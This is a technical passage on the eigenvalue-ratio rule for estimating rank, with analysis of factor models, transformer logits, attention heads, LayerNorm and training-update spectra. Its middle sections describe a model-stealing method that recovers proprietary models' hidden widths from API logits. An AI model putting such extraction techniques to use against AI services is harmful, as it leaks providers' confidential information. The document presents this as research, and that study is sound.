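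For a flat spectrum with 4,096 equal eigenvalues, the ratio at position zero is about 490, so the rule returns zero. For less even spectra, the result depends on how much of the total variance the first direction holds. If it holds 1% and m is 4,096, the ratio at position zero is about 12. The rule then returns zero unless a later ratio exceeds 12, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5 between singular values. Including position zero is useful for activations, whose variance may be spread over many directions.

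### Why the largest ratio finds the factors

These methods assume that each observation x, a list of d numbers, has the form

x = μ + Bf + u.

Here μ is the mean, f holds the values of K factors, and u is noise. The d × K matrix B holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each coordinate. If the factors have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise, the covariance matrix of x is BBᵀ + Σu, where Σu is the covariance matrix of the noise.

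The usual guarantee applies as the number of coordinates, d, grows. Fan, Wang and colleagues state its central condition, called pervasiveness: the K nonzero eigenvalues of BBᵀ must grow at least in proportion to d, while the largest eigenvalue of Σu stays below a fixed bound. The first part holds if every factor affects a substantial share of the coordinates, because its contributions to them add up. A factor with a loading of 0.5 on every coordinate has an eigenvalue of 100 when d is 400 and 1,024 when d is 4,096. Noise that is mostly uncorrelated across coordinates doesn't add up in this way.

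The ratio λK/λK+1 therefore grows without limit as d grows. The ratios before position K stay bounded if the factors are all of similar strength, and so do the ratios after it, as long as the noise eigenvalues up to kmax don't approach zero. The ratio at K eventually becomes the largest, and the probability that the rule returns K tends to one, which makes the rule a consistent estimator of K.

A ratio computed from a finite sample can be much smaller than the true ratio. Fan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a factor model with two factors and 1,000 observations of 400 coordinates. The loadings have a variance of 1/4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The true variance is about 125 along each factor and 25 in every other direction, so the true eigenvalue ratio is 5. But sampling spreads out the noise eigenvalues, and the largest reaches about 67. The factors' sample eigenvalues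 are about 138, according to a standard formula in Feng's book. The expected ratio is therefore only 2.1, or 1.4 for singular values.

According to the same theory, a direction separates from the noise bulk only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n) times the noise variance. This threshold is 1.32 with ten rows per dimension and 1.1 with a hundred. Li, Wang and Yao prove that a similar threshold exists for Lam and Yao's time-series matrix. A factor below the threshold produces a sample eigenvalue at the edge of the noise bulk, so no rule based on gaps can detect it.

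Factors of unequal strength cause trouble even when all of them are far above the noise. Consider the eigenvalues

1,000, 900, 30, 28, 1, 0.9

The ratios are 1.11, 30, 1.07, 28 and 1.11. The rule returns 2 and misses the next pair, which is nearly as well separated from the values after it. Li, Wang and Yao make this criticism of Lam and Yao's guarantee, which requires all the factors to grow at the same rate. Lam and Yao propose a second pass to find the next strongest group, which would recover all four here. But an analyst doesn't know in advance how many levels of strength there are. Li, Wang and Yao's estimator instead uses a threshold to decide when neighbouring eigenvalues are close enough to count as noise. This allows several levels of strength, but it assumes independent noise with the same variance in every coordinate.

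Fan, Guo and Zheng also give a counterexample in which the estimators overestimate the number of factors, K. They give a single coordinate a large noise variance of its own, which produces one more large eigenvalue. Under mild conditions, the eigenvalue ratio, the growth ratio and both of Onatski's estimators then return at least K + 1 with a probability that tends to one. We can't distinguish this coordinate from a factor using the spectrum alone, since both appear as one large value.

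To fix this, they use the correlation matrix, in which every coordinate has variance one, and count the eigenvalues above 1 + √(d/(n − 1)) after correcting them for sampling bias. This works because they define a common factor as one that affects at least two coordinates. That definition makes sense for share prices or test scores, but a language model might use a single coordinate with a large variance, so discounting it is a decision about what the rank should count.

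### A condition for finite samples

Feng gives a condition for the ratio rule that doesn't require the data to grow without limit. The condition applies to a modified covariance matrix. To compute it, Feng subtracts a robust estimate of the centre from each row, divides the result by its length, and averages the products xxᵀ. Every row then has length one, so a first token with a vector 1,000 times as long as the others would count no more than any other token. The eigenvalues of this matrix, written ηk, add up to one.

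If the data have elliptical symmetry, meaning that their distribution is a stretched version of one that looks the same from every direction, the matrix has the same principal directions as the original, in the same order, but its eigenvalues are different. With only two directions, for example, a variance ratio of 36 becomes 6.

Theorem 6.11 in the book has two conditions. The true ratio at K must be above one by some margin γ > 0:

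ηK/ηK+1 ≥ 1 + γ

The bound τ on the error in the estimated eigenvalues must also be small enough:

τ ≤ γ/(4(2 + γ)) · ηK+1

According to the theorem, the rule then returns K with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t), where t sets the desired confidence. With L = ln(2d) + t, the error bound is

τ = √(8L/n) + 4L/(3n) + (8cμ/c0)·√((d + t)/(nd)).

The first two terms cover sampling error, and the third covers the error in locating the centre. In the third term, cμ reflects how accurately one can estimate the centre, and c0 reflects how far the rows stay from it.

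The error must be smaller than a fraction of ηK+1, the first eigenvalue after the gap, and that fraction depends on the size of the gap. The error can be up to 24% of ηK+1 when the eigenvalue ratio is 36, but only up to 1.2% when the ratio is 1.1.

The theorem leaves out an assumption, and without it the conclusion is false. In the proof, Feng first shows that the estimated ratio at K stays above 1 + γ/2. Feng then states that no other true ratio is larger than the one at K, which the theorem doesn't require, and concludes that all the other estimated ratios stay below 1 + γ/2. If the squares in the example, scaled to sum to one, were the true eigenvalues of a model with three factors, both conditions would hold for K = 3 in a large enough sample, but with kmax = 7 the rule would still return 7. Ruling out larger ratios isn't enough either, because the estimate of an equally large ratio elsewhere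 could exceed the one at K by chance.

A complete condition is easy to write down. If no estimated eigenvalue is off by more than τ, the rule returns K whenever

(ηK − τ)/(ηK+1 + τ) > (ηj + τ)/(ηj+1 − τ)

for every other j up to kmax, with τ smaller than every ηj+1 involved. The left side is the smallest value that the ratio at K can take, and the right side is the largest value that a competing ratio can take. For the unscaled squares in the example and kmax = 6, this holds for errors up to about 0.44. The tightest competitor is position 6, where the eigenvalues are smallest. For kmax = 7 the condition fails even when τ is zero.

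Feng's bound is also hard to satisfy at the width of a language model. If the eigenvalues after the gap are all equal, none can exceed the average, 1/d. The allowed error is then below 1/(4d), however large the gap is. With d = 4,096 and 95% confidence, the first term of τ alone requires about 29 billion rows, while Wang and colleagues used 10 million. The bound is loose because the proof uses 1 as the upper limit on the sampling variance when η1 would be enough. The rule may therefore work with far fewer rows, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

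### Assumptions that activations may break

The factor model has a noise term with no obvious counterpart in a language model. Given the same text, a language model produces the same activations apart from rounding, so almost all the variation in an activation matrix comes from variation in the text. The remainder after the strongest directions consists largely of weaker ones, any of which the model may use. The theory can still describe such a spectrum if the remainder is flat, but there is no general reason to expect this.

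The rule can give a misleading cutoff when the singular values decline smoothly. Suppose they follow a power law, σk = k^(−a) for some positive a. The gap ratio at k is then ((k + 1)/k)^a, which is largest at k = 1, so the rule returns 1 even though the spectrum has no break. With a = 0.5, the first three ratios are 1.41, 1.22 and 1.15. The rule would miss a real drop by a factor of 1.3 at position 50 because the first ratio is larger, though that ratio reflects only the shape of the curve. Weighting the ratios by signal strength or testing them against chance would change how such a case is treated, but neither is part of the basic rule.

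The assumption of equal strength is also doubtful. Suppose two properties of the text each add a vector to the activation whenever they occur, and the two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. One property occurs in 1% of tokens and the other in 0.01%. A property that occurs with probability q contributes a variance proportional to q(1 − q), so the first has about 99 times the variance of the second and a singular value about ten times as large. Differences in frequency alone can create a wide range of strengths, and the rule may return only the most common group.

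Pervasiveness also concerns a sequence of datasets with more and more coordinates. Economists can imagine adding more companies to a panel of share prices while the same few factors keep driving the prices. A trained language model, however, has a fixed width, and a wider model is a different model that may not use the same directions. Collecting more text adds rows but no coordinates, so it makes the estimated ratios more precise without making the true ratio at K larger.

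Elliptical symmetry is unlikely to hold exactly either. Activations for the days of the week form seven groups around a ring, while an elliptical distribution would make every direction in the plane equally likely after suitable rescaling. The singular values still describe the variance correctly in such cases, so the ratio rule still identifies where the spectrum drops most sharply. But the proofs that the position of this drop equals the number of factors no longer apply, and a large ratio alone does not establish that a new sample would give the same directions.

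## Checking the rule where the true rank is known

The theorems behind the ratio rule assume a kind of noise that language models may not have. A simpler check is to apply the rule to matrices whose rank follows from the model's design. Transformers contain many of these, because they often map a vector to fewer dimensions before expanding it again.

### Why the architecture creates exact gaps

Let the rows of H be a model's last hidden vectors for n prompts, each with d coordinates, and let W be the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit matrix is

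L = HWᵀ.

Each row of L is a combination of the d rows of Wᵀ, so the rank of L is at most d. If W has rank d, different hidden vectors always give different logits, so L has the same rank as H. L therefore has rank exactly d when H and W both have rank d.

For example, with 5,000 prompts and a width of 2,048, L has 5,000 singular values, and in exact arithmetic the last 2,952 are zero. Rounding errors make the computed values small but nonzero, so the gap ratio at position 2,048 is very large but finite. The search can find this drop only if kmax is above the ceiling, which an ordinary search for a smaller rank does not require.

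Some models add a fixed bias to the logits, which can raise the rank by one. Using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, can also raise it by one because they differ from logits by one constant per row. Subtracting each row's mean over the vocabulary removes that constant, so logits and log-probabilities then give the same matrix. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states a matching theorem for the probabilities themselves.

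The bound holds only if each column stands for a single next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) uses continuations of several tokens instead. The hidden vector then depends on both the row and the column, so the matrix is no longer a product of two narrow ones. Its singular values fall roughly as a power law, i^(−α). If α is above 1/2, then for any chosen accuracy some fixed rank is enough, however large the matrix. But a power law has no gap to mark that rank.

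The same proof shows that the rank of a head's value-output product is at most the width of the head. The same limit applies to the query-key product, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, so each head has a width of 64. Each product has 768 singular values, of which at least 704 are zero.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post that its author is still revising, reports query-key spectra for every head in GPT-2. In most heads, the largest of the 64 nonzero eigenvalues is only about four times the smallest. The corresponding singular values differ by a factor of about two, so any ratio between them is much smaller than the drop to rounding error after position 64. In a minority of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are so close to zero that the gap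 is not visible in the plots, although the rank of those heads is still at most 64.

In some larger models, the largest eigenvalue is millions of times the smallest nonzero one, so the corresponding ratio of singular values is more than 1,000. Precision then matters because rounding the entries of the product of the two weight matrices can raise its rank above 64, and the errors may hide the smallest true singular values. Rounding the two matrices before multiplying them can't raise the rank above 64.

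Factoring WV = E1R1 and WOᵀ = E2R2, where E1 and E2 have orthonormal columns, avoids both the zeros and the large product. The 64 × 64 matrix R1R2ᵀ has the same singular values as the product, without the 704 zeros. It is the better matrix for checking whether a head uses fewer than 64 directions.

### Results for six open models

The clearest test of the rule comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which uses a model's outputs to estimate its width. The paper reports widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. To validate the method, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also applied it to six models with published widths. They collected logits for random prompts and estimated the width as the k with the largest drop in the logarithm of the singular values, which is the ratio rule.

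| Model | True width | Width from the ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

In five of the six models, the central estimate is off by at most one. This is far more accurate than we would expect from the factor models in the previous section, where a true eigenvalue ratio of 5 shrank to about 2.1 in the sample. Here the only noise is rounding error, which is tiny compared with almost any direction the model produces.

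The spectrum of the rounding errors is also nearly flat. Suppose we take 2,100 rows of logits from Pythia-1.4B, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The last 52 singular values then come from rounding errors. If these errors behave like independent noise, the largest of the 52 values is only about 7% above the smallest, so the tail contains no large ratio that could make the rule give the wrong rank.

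The number of rows still has to exceed the width. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 2,048 rows from Pythia-1.4B, every singular value was well above rounding error. The ratio rule would still return a number for such a matrix, but it could not be the width. With more rows, the count of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048, the model's width. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with more prompts to see whether the drop stays in the same position.

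The logits don't have to cover the whole vocabulary. The logits for any subset of more than d tokens will almost always have the same rank, so the decomposition can take much less compute.

Carlini and colleagues also tested versions of LLaMA 7B with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and recovered the same width from the same number of prompts. This is expected, because the rounded models still compute their logits from a hidden vector with 4,096 coordinates.

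In another experiment, they extended the final weight matrix of GPT-2 Small to 1,024 dimensions after training. The rule then estimated a larger width from the singular values of the logits, although the model had learned nothing new. The rule counted the directions that reached the logits, including ones that training had never used.

### Why GPT-2 Small gives 757

GPT-2 Small is the only clear miss in the table. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts and decomposed them directly. At the default precision, they found only 757 directions. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, they found all 768, but about a dozen singular values were much smaller than the rest.

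The exact rank is therefore 768, while 757 is the numerical rank at the default precision. The paper describes that default as 32-bit in one place and as bfloat16 in another, so it is hard to say how small the missing directions are. In 64-bit arithmetic, the logit matrix's singular values should have two drops, one near 757 and one at 768. The drop at 768 will have the larger ratio if the last dozen values lie far enough above the rounding error, which is much lower at that precision. The rank chosen by the ratio rule could then change from 757 to 768 without any change to the weights.

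The output matrix has a similar drop. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) multiplied this matrix by the learned scaling factors of the last normalisation step and found that the singular values of the combined matrix fall sharply to near zero around position 755. One possible explanation for both drops is that about a dozen coordinates have very small scaling factors, which would shrink both the hidden vectors after that step and the corresponding directions in the combined matrix.

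### The direction that LayerNorm removes

The last normalisation step can also change the rank by exactly one. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which transforms a hidden vector x as follows:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here m(x) is the average of the vector's coordinates, Var(x) is their variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and γ and β are learned vectors. After the subtraction, the coordinates of every vector add up to zero, so the vectors lie in a space of only d − 1 dimensions. Multiplying by γ can't restore the missing dimension, but adding β usually does.

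A small example has three centred vectors with three coordinates each:

(1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1)

They span only two directions, since they add up to zero. Adding β = (1, 1, 1) gives

(2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2)

and these span all three. The average of the new vectors is (1, 1, 1), so subtracting it recovers the original three and the rank falls back to two.

Subtracting the logits' average over all prompts also removes the contribution of β and lowers their rank from d to d − 1. LayerNorm, by contrast, subtracts an average over the coordinates of a single vector.

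LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without subtracting their average. Before any learned scaling, this gives every vector the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this fact to show that a model's outputs lie on a stretched sphere. Like the circle in the first section, a sphere extends in every direction of its surrounding space, so subtracting the average over prompts doesn't lower the linear rank.

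Carlini and colleagues confirmed this difference from logits alone. After they subtracted the average, the dth singular value dropped for the GPT-2 and Pythia architectures but not for LLaMA. To check whether biases alone could produce the drop, they also tested Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with bias terms, and found no drop.

The test always worked at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, it required subtracting the average logits over all prompts, because subtracting a single prompt's logits was not reliable enough. It also helped to compute that average at the lower precision before converting everything to 64 bits for the decomposition.

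The same explanation may not apply to the 1,599 and 2,047 in the table, although both models use LayerNorm. Pythia-6.9B also uses it and gave 4,096, and the stated uncertainty of ±1 covers the difference anyway. For centred activations taken just after a LayerNorm, though, a rank of d − 1 is expected from the architecture and needs no further explanation.

### Coarse or incomplete outputs

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the gap remains when each logit is replaced with its token's position in the model's ranking. This replacement is nonlinear, so the rank bound no longer applies. In Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, the singular values still dropped sharply right after the 512th.

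Their explanation assumes that the logits are roughly Gaussian, vary by about the same amount for every token, and are weakly correlated with each other. If the correlation between two tokens' logits is r, the correlation between their rankings is (6/π)·arcsin(r/2), which is about 0.955r when r is small. The correlation matrix of the rankings is therefore nearly 0.955 times that of the logits, except that its diagonal entries are still 1. The extra 0.045 on the diagonal raises every zero eigenvalue to about 0.045.

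With a vocabulary of 50,304, the 512 nonzero eigenvalues of the original correlation matrix average about 98, or 94 after scaling. The scaled average is about 2,100 times the new floor, which corresponds to a ratio of about 46 between singular values. The weakest of the 512 directions will be closer to the floor. Finlayson and colleagues found that, in real data, the equal-variance assumption held well and the Gaussian assumption held only roughly.

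The rule is less reliable when the data are noisy or incomplete. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the widths of 32 open models from incomplete tables of log-probabilities. The leading eigenvalues spread over several orders of magnitude and ran into a fairly flat tail, with no clean break for the largest-gap rule to detect. They had used eigenvalues instead of singular values to "amplify the signal", but squaring the singular values can't change which ratio between consecutive values is largest. They then switched to a method that looks for the sharpest bend in a transformed version of the spectrum. It found the exact width for 4 models and came within 10% for 12, with an average error of 23%.

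Even the four exact results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method rounds its estimate to a multiple of 128. A raw estimate can be off by almost 64 and still count as exact. Rounding also means the method can never return the smallest width in the test set, 576, which isn't a multiple of 128. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate stayed well below the model's width of 4,096. Ellis and colleagues attribute such misses to insufficient data, in which case the method can give only a lower bound.

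### Whether the model needs these directions

A drop at the width separates the singular values produced by the model from those caused by rounding error. We can't tell from this drop how many of the directions above it matter for prediction, or whether the ones below it are useless.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tested how many directions the output matrix needs by freezing several trained models and training new output matrices of limited rank for them on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse only when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. LLaMA 7B's logits have a gap at 4,096, so the gap can be at several times the rank needed for good average predictions. The other 3,000 or so directions may still be used, because an average can hide worse predictions on rare kinds of text.

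In theory, the minimum is even lower for a narrow task. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a hidden width of two is enough to give the most likely next token the correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if the tokens' output vectors are placed around a circle, a hidden vector that points towards one of them gives that token the highest logit, and making the hidden vector longer raises the token's probability. The proof shows that a model could represent such a solution, but training may not find it.

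Directions below a gap can also be important. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer that write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions with tiny singular values in the output matrix. Writing to these directions barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the hidden vector longer. LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

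Suppose the part of a centred hidden vector that affects the logits has length 10, and the neurons add a component of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length rises to 14.1, so after LayerNorm the useful part is only 0.71 times as long as it would have been without the added component. If the top token's logit was 2 above the next one, its lead falls to 1.41. The top token goes from 7.4 to 4.1 times as likely as the next, and the ranking stays the same.

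To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first with LayerNorm working normally and then with its divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were similar. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant changed the effect substantially, in some cases removing most of it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later found the same kind of neuron in GPT-2 Medium. Disabling the three strongest changed the model's confidence much more than its loss.

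Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found another use for weak directions in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the output matrix has one very large singular value, so the ratio rule would probably return 1. The remaining values decline slowly, then drop faster at the end. Cancedda studied the last 5% of the directions, or 256 out of 5,120. He chose this cutoff himself, and it does not fall at a gap. When he filtered the output of one early MLP layer, the loss stayed high until he let these 256 directions through.

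The last 256 directions carry the long first-token vector behind attention sinks. Cancedda checked this by swapping the filtered components between different texts instead of deleting them. The swap leaves the first token intact because its vector is the same in every text. With this change, the last 256 directions no longer caused a sudden change in the loss, but filtering only the first token brought it back. When he kept those 256 directions and removed another 25% of the total after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

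## Gaps in parameter updates during training

A model's architecture fixes the rank of its logits but not the rank of the updates that training makes to its parameters. Yongzhong Xu applied the ratio rule to such updates in two single-author preprints of March 2026. The experimental paper, whose update matrices appeared in earlier sections, follows gaps through the training of two language models. The theory paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, proposes an explanation and tests it on further models. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) builds on this analysis and *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) cites it, but these uses are not replications.

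### A small model trained on stories

For the first experiment, Xu trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. He used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's change based on the recent size of its gradients. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. He trained the model four times with different random seeds, each time for 10,000 steps, and saved the parameters every 200 steps.

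Each run gives 50 updates. A window of ten consecutive updates covers 2,000 steps, and sliding it forward one update at a time gives 41 spectra. Xu tracked the ratio σ2/σ3, which went through three phases. Its peak averaged 1.75 across the seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

| Phase | Training steps | σ2/σ3 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1,000 to 5,000 | from about 1.2 to its peak | 70–80% of the total improvement |
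| Plateau | 5,000 to 7,000 | near its peak, 1.58 to 1.91 depending on the seed | improves slowly |
| Collapse | 7,000 to 9,000 | falls below 1.20 | levels off |

The collapse came at about step 7,500 in all four runs, give or take 300 steps, so the pattern is reproducible in this set-up. But the runs shared their data, architecture and settings, which makes their similar timing weak evidence for Xu's claim that the pattern is universal.

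The link to validation loss varies more between seeds. Over whole runs, the absolute correlation between σ2/σ3 and the loss was 0.74, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Xu compared this with the length of the average update, which can be computed without singular values. The corresponding correlations were 0.71, 0.37, 0.67 and 0.27, slightly higher on average.

Within the collapse phase alone, the correlation with σ2/σ3 averaged 0.94 when Xu placed the phase boundaries where the ratio changed direction, and 0.64 when he used a fixed threshold. High correlations are easy to get here because any two quantities that fall steadily over the same short period correlate strongly.

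### GPT-2 through a change of data

The second experiment used 60 saved copies of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, from step 13,800 to step 25,600. The model trained on FineWeb until step 17,600 and then on OpenWebText, both large collections of web text. This time Xu tracked σ3/σ4, which peaked at about 1.12 and had a correlation of 0.87 with validation loss.

He computed the correlation for the ratio of every pair of neighbouring singular values and chose σ3/σ4 because its correlation, 0.87, was the strongest. Because he selected the ratio this way, the 0.87 isn't independent evidence that position 3 is special. The next ratio, σ4/σ5, reached 0.86.

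Three methods for detecting a sudden change in σ3/σ4 placed it 200 to 400 steps after the switch to new text. However, the learning rate also went from a decaying schedule to a constant value at the switch, so the ratio may have responded to that change as well as to the new text. Validation loss fell from 3.291 to 3.162 at the first checkpoint after the switch, which is just as easy to notice. Xu acknowledges that at this scale the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss.

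The ratio might still be useful if it gave an earlier warning. Xu checked this with Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another. With windows of ten updates, the loss helped predict the ratio much more than the ratio helped predict the loss. With windows of 20, only the ratio helped predict the loss (p = 0.002). With windows of 30, both directions were significant, and the evidence was again stronger for the loss predicting the ratio (p = 0.003 against 0.032). Xu advises caution with these p-values because there are so few checkpoints. Neighbouring windows also share most of their updates, which leaves little independent data.

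### The quoted ranks are not the ratio rule's answers

The experimental paper adopts the ratio rule, which usually gives ranks of 1 for TinyStories and 2 for GPT-2, but it reports ranks of 2 and 3. The theory paper explains that the reported ranks come from the correlation with loss.

| Model | Quoted rank | Ratio at that position | Most frequent answer of the ratio rule | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
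| TinyStories | 2 | mean 1.36, peak 1.79 | 1, in 56 of 72 windows | mean 2.17, peak 5.90 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | mean 1.08, peak 1.12 | 2, in 21 of 41 windows | mean 1.73, peak 2.86 |

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu argues that the largest ratio marks a gap that has already settled, while directions are still changing at the next position out. That may be a good reason to watch σ3/σ4, but it is a different rule from choosing the largest ratio, and it depends on the loss, which the spectrum doesn't contain. The summary table of the theory paper still lists 3 and 2 as results of the ratio rule.

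The correlation rule is also sensitive to window size. In GPT-2 it picks σ3/σ4 for windows of ten updates but σ1/σ2 for windows of 20 and 30, so the rank drops from 3 to 1. This drop counts against the experimental paper's argument that the low ranks can't be an artifact of the window because an artifact would vary with window size.

This confusion also affects a comparison between optimisers. Muon replaces the averaged gradient of a weight matrix, M = UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which sets all its singular values to one. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports a rank of 1 when Muon trains the TinyStories model and 2 when AdamW does, though both reached a similar validation loss. But the ratio rule also gives 1 for AdamW in most windows of the main experiment, so the difference may come from mixing the two definitions.

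The largest ratios did differ, at 3 to 5 for Muon and 10 to 30 for AdamW. These come from updates measured at every step, so they aren't comparable with the table above. Muon also ran with a learning rate five times as high for most of its weights. Xu calls the results preliminary.

### Whether the smaller values are noise

The two papers disagree about whether the gap marks the edge of the noise or lies inside the signal. There is noise because each training step uses only a small batch of text.

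The theory paper's argument that all ten singular values are signal uses a detection threshold from random matrix theory,

ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4),

where ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter, p is the number of parameters and W is the number of updates. In every window, the smallest singular value was 8 to 63 times this threshold, with a median of 53 for TinyStories and 56 for GPT-2. Xu concludes that noise is negligible.

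But the threshold applies to the strength of a signal before noise is added, whereas the observed singular values already include the noise. Suppose there is no signal at all. Each update is then a random vector of length about ν√p, and the ten vectors are almost at right angles, so all ten singular values are about ν√p. Dividing by the threshold gives

(p/(W − 1))^(1/4).

This is about 65 for the 163 million entries that Xu lists for the TinyStories parameter vector, whatever the value of ν. (He doesn't explain why a model with 51 million parameters has a vector of that length.) Pure noise would pass the test by a slightly wider margin than the real updates did, so passing it is no evidence that the smaller values are signal.

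The paper also estimates the threshold directly, at about 1.3. With the stated formula and inputs, the result is about 0.0000034.

It also isn't established that the gap marks a boundary between signal and noise. Noise of equal strength in every update gives nearly equal singular values, so a clear gap requires something else, but that could be updates of different lengths. When the updates are at right angles, XXᵀ is diagonal and the singular values are the lengths of the updates. If three of ten updates are 12% longer than the rest, σ3/σ4 is 1.12, the same as the peak in GPT-2. A change in learning rate could easily cause a difference of that size. Scaling every update to length one before the decomposition would remove this effect.

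### Curvature as the proposed cause

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* attributes the gap to the curvature of the loss. Curvature, written h, measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move in a given direction. Trained networks typically have a few directions with far higher curvature than the rest, and a huge number that are almost flat.

Take gradient descent with a learning rate η and constant curvature. Each step multiplies the gradient along a direction by 1 − ηh, which is close to e^(−ηh) when ηh is small. If the gradient along that direction starts at G, the squared movements over W steps add up to approximately

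d² = η²G²(1 + e^(−2ηh) + e^(−4ηh) + ... + e^(−2ηh(W−1))).

The sum in brackets is about W for a flat direction, where the updates stay the same size, and close to 1 for a sharply curved direction, where the parameters soon reach the minimum. With η = 0.001 and W = 10, a curvature of 1 gives a sum of 9.9 and a curvature of 1,000 gives 1.2. If both directions start with the same gradient, their strengths d differ by a factor of 2.9. A jump in curvature between two directions can therefore create a gap.

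The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- Noise is much weaker than even the smallest signal.
- The signal has a largest ratio far above 1. This assumes much of what the theory should explain, and 1.12 hardly satisfies it.
- The directions change slowly within a window.
- Applying the optimiser's rescaling and the matrix of curvatures in either order gives the same result. This holds exactly for plain gradient descent, approximately at best for AdamW, and probably not for Muon.

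The paper is also inconsistent about which directions are strong. Its first assumption is that the dominant directions have the highest curvatures, but its formula gives the greatest strength to the directions with the lowest. If two of ten directions are sharply curved, the formula puts them at the end of the sorted list, so the gap comes after position 8.

Flat directions don't really appear separately, though. Their gradients barely change from step to step, so they add nearly the same vector to every update and merge into a single direction of steady drift. That would favour a gap after the first singular value, which is where the ratio rule usually finds it in TinyStories. If ten updates have equal length and every pair has cosine c, then

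σ1/σ2 = √((1 + 9c)/(1 − c)).

A cosine of 0.27 between updates is enough to produce a ratio of 2.17, the average largest ratio in that model, so this explanation works even if the updates point only partly in the same direction.

Xu also derives an upper limit on the rank, which is the number of curvatures above a threshold of roughly 1/(ηW). The threshold is 100 for TinyStories and 3,333 for GPT-2, and Xu expects two or three curvatures above it for TinyStories and three or four for GPT-2. These numbers fit the reported ranks. However, the formula treats each row as one optimiser step, while each row in the main experiments is the sum of 200 steps. Replacing W with the 2,000 steps in a window lowers the thresholds to 0.5 and about 17. Many more directions could then qualify, so the agreement is not good evidence for the theory.

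### Why a gap might last

A second argument concerns gaps that already exist, and it doesn't need the assumption about the optimiser. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the leading k directions can rotate when XXᵀ changes. The sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by σₖ² − σₖ₊₁². In the eight-value example, σ₃² − σ₄² is 35, so a change of size 3.5 can rotate the leading three directions by at most about 6°. If the fourth value were 5.5 instead of 1, the limit would be about 37°.

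Xu suggests a feedback loop in which a wide gap keeps the directions stable, stable directions let successive updates add up, and the updates' accumulated strength keeps the gap wide.

The loop is plausible, but it doesn't single out the largest ratio, because the theorem uses the difference between eigenvalues. In the example, that difference is 36 at position 1, slightly more than at position 3, although the ratio at position 1 is only 1.25. The paper says the largest ratio also gives the tightest limit when one gap dominates, but this example shows that it doesn't always do so.

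The experimental support is mixed. One part of the theory predicts that wide gaps tend to shrink, which would give a negative correlation between a gap's size and its rate of change, but the correlation in GPT-2 was +0.08. Xu considers this inconclusive because other terms in the equation may hide the effect and testing them requires curvature measurements.

He also tested whether a direction's stability helps predict how much it contributes to learning, using a model trained on three arithmetic tasks. With windows of 30 updates, including stability raised the rank correlation with the estimated contribution from 0.63 to 0.75. With windows of ten, as in the main experiments, it lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.21, because ten updates provided too little data to estimate stability.

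### Learning strong patterns first

Training can also open a gap because a network learns strong patterns before weak ones. The simplest case is a network with two linear layers. Suppose its inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and the map it has to learn has singular values s1 and s2. If both layers start small, equal in strength and aligned with the map, each singular value a of the product of the layers follows

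da/dt = 2a(s − a).

It grows slowly at first because a is small, then quickly, and then levels off at s. A larger s makes this happen sooner.

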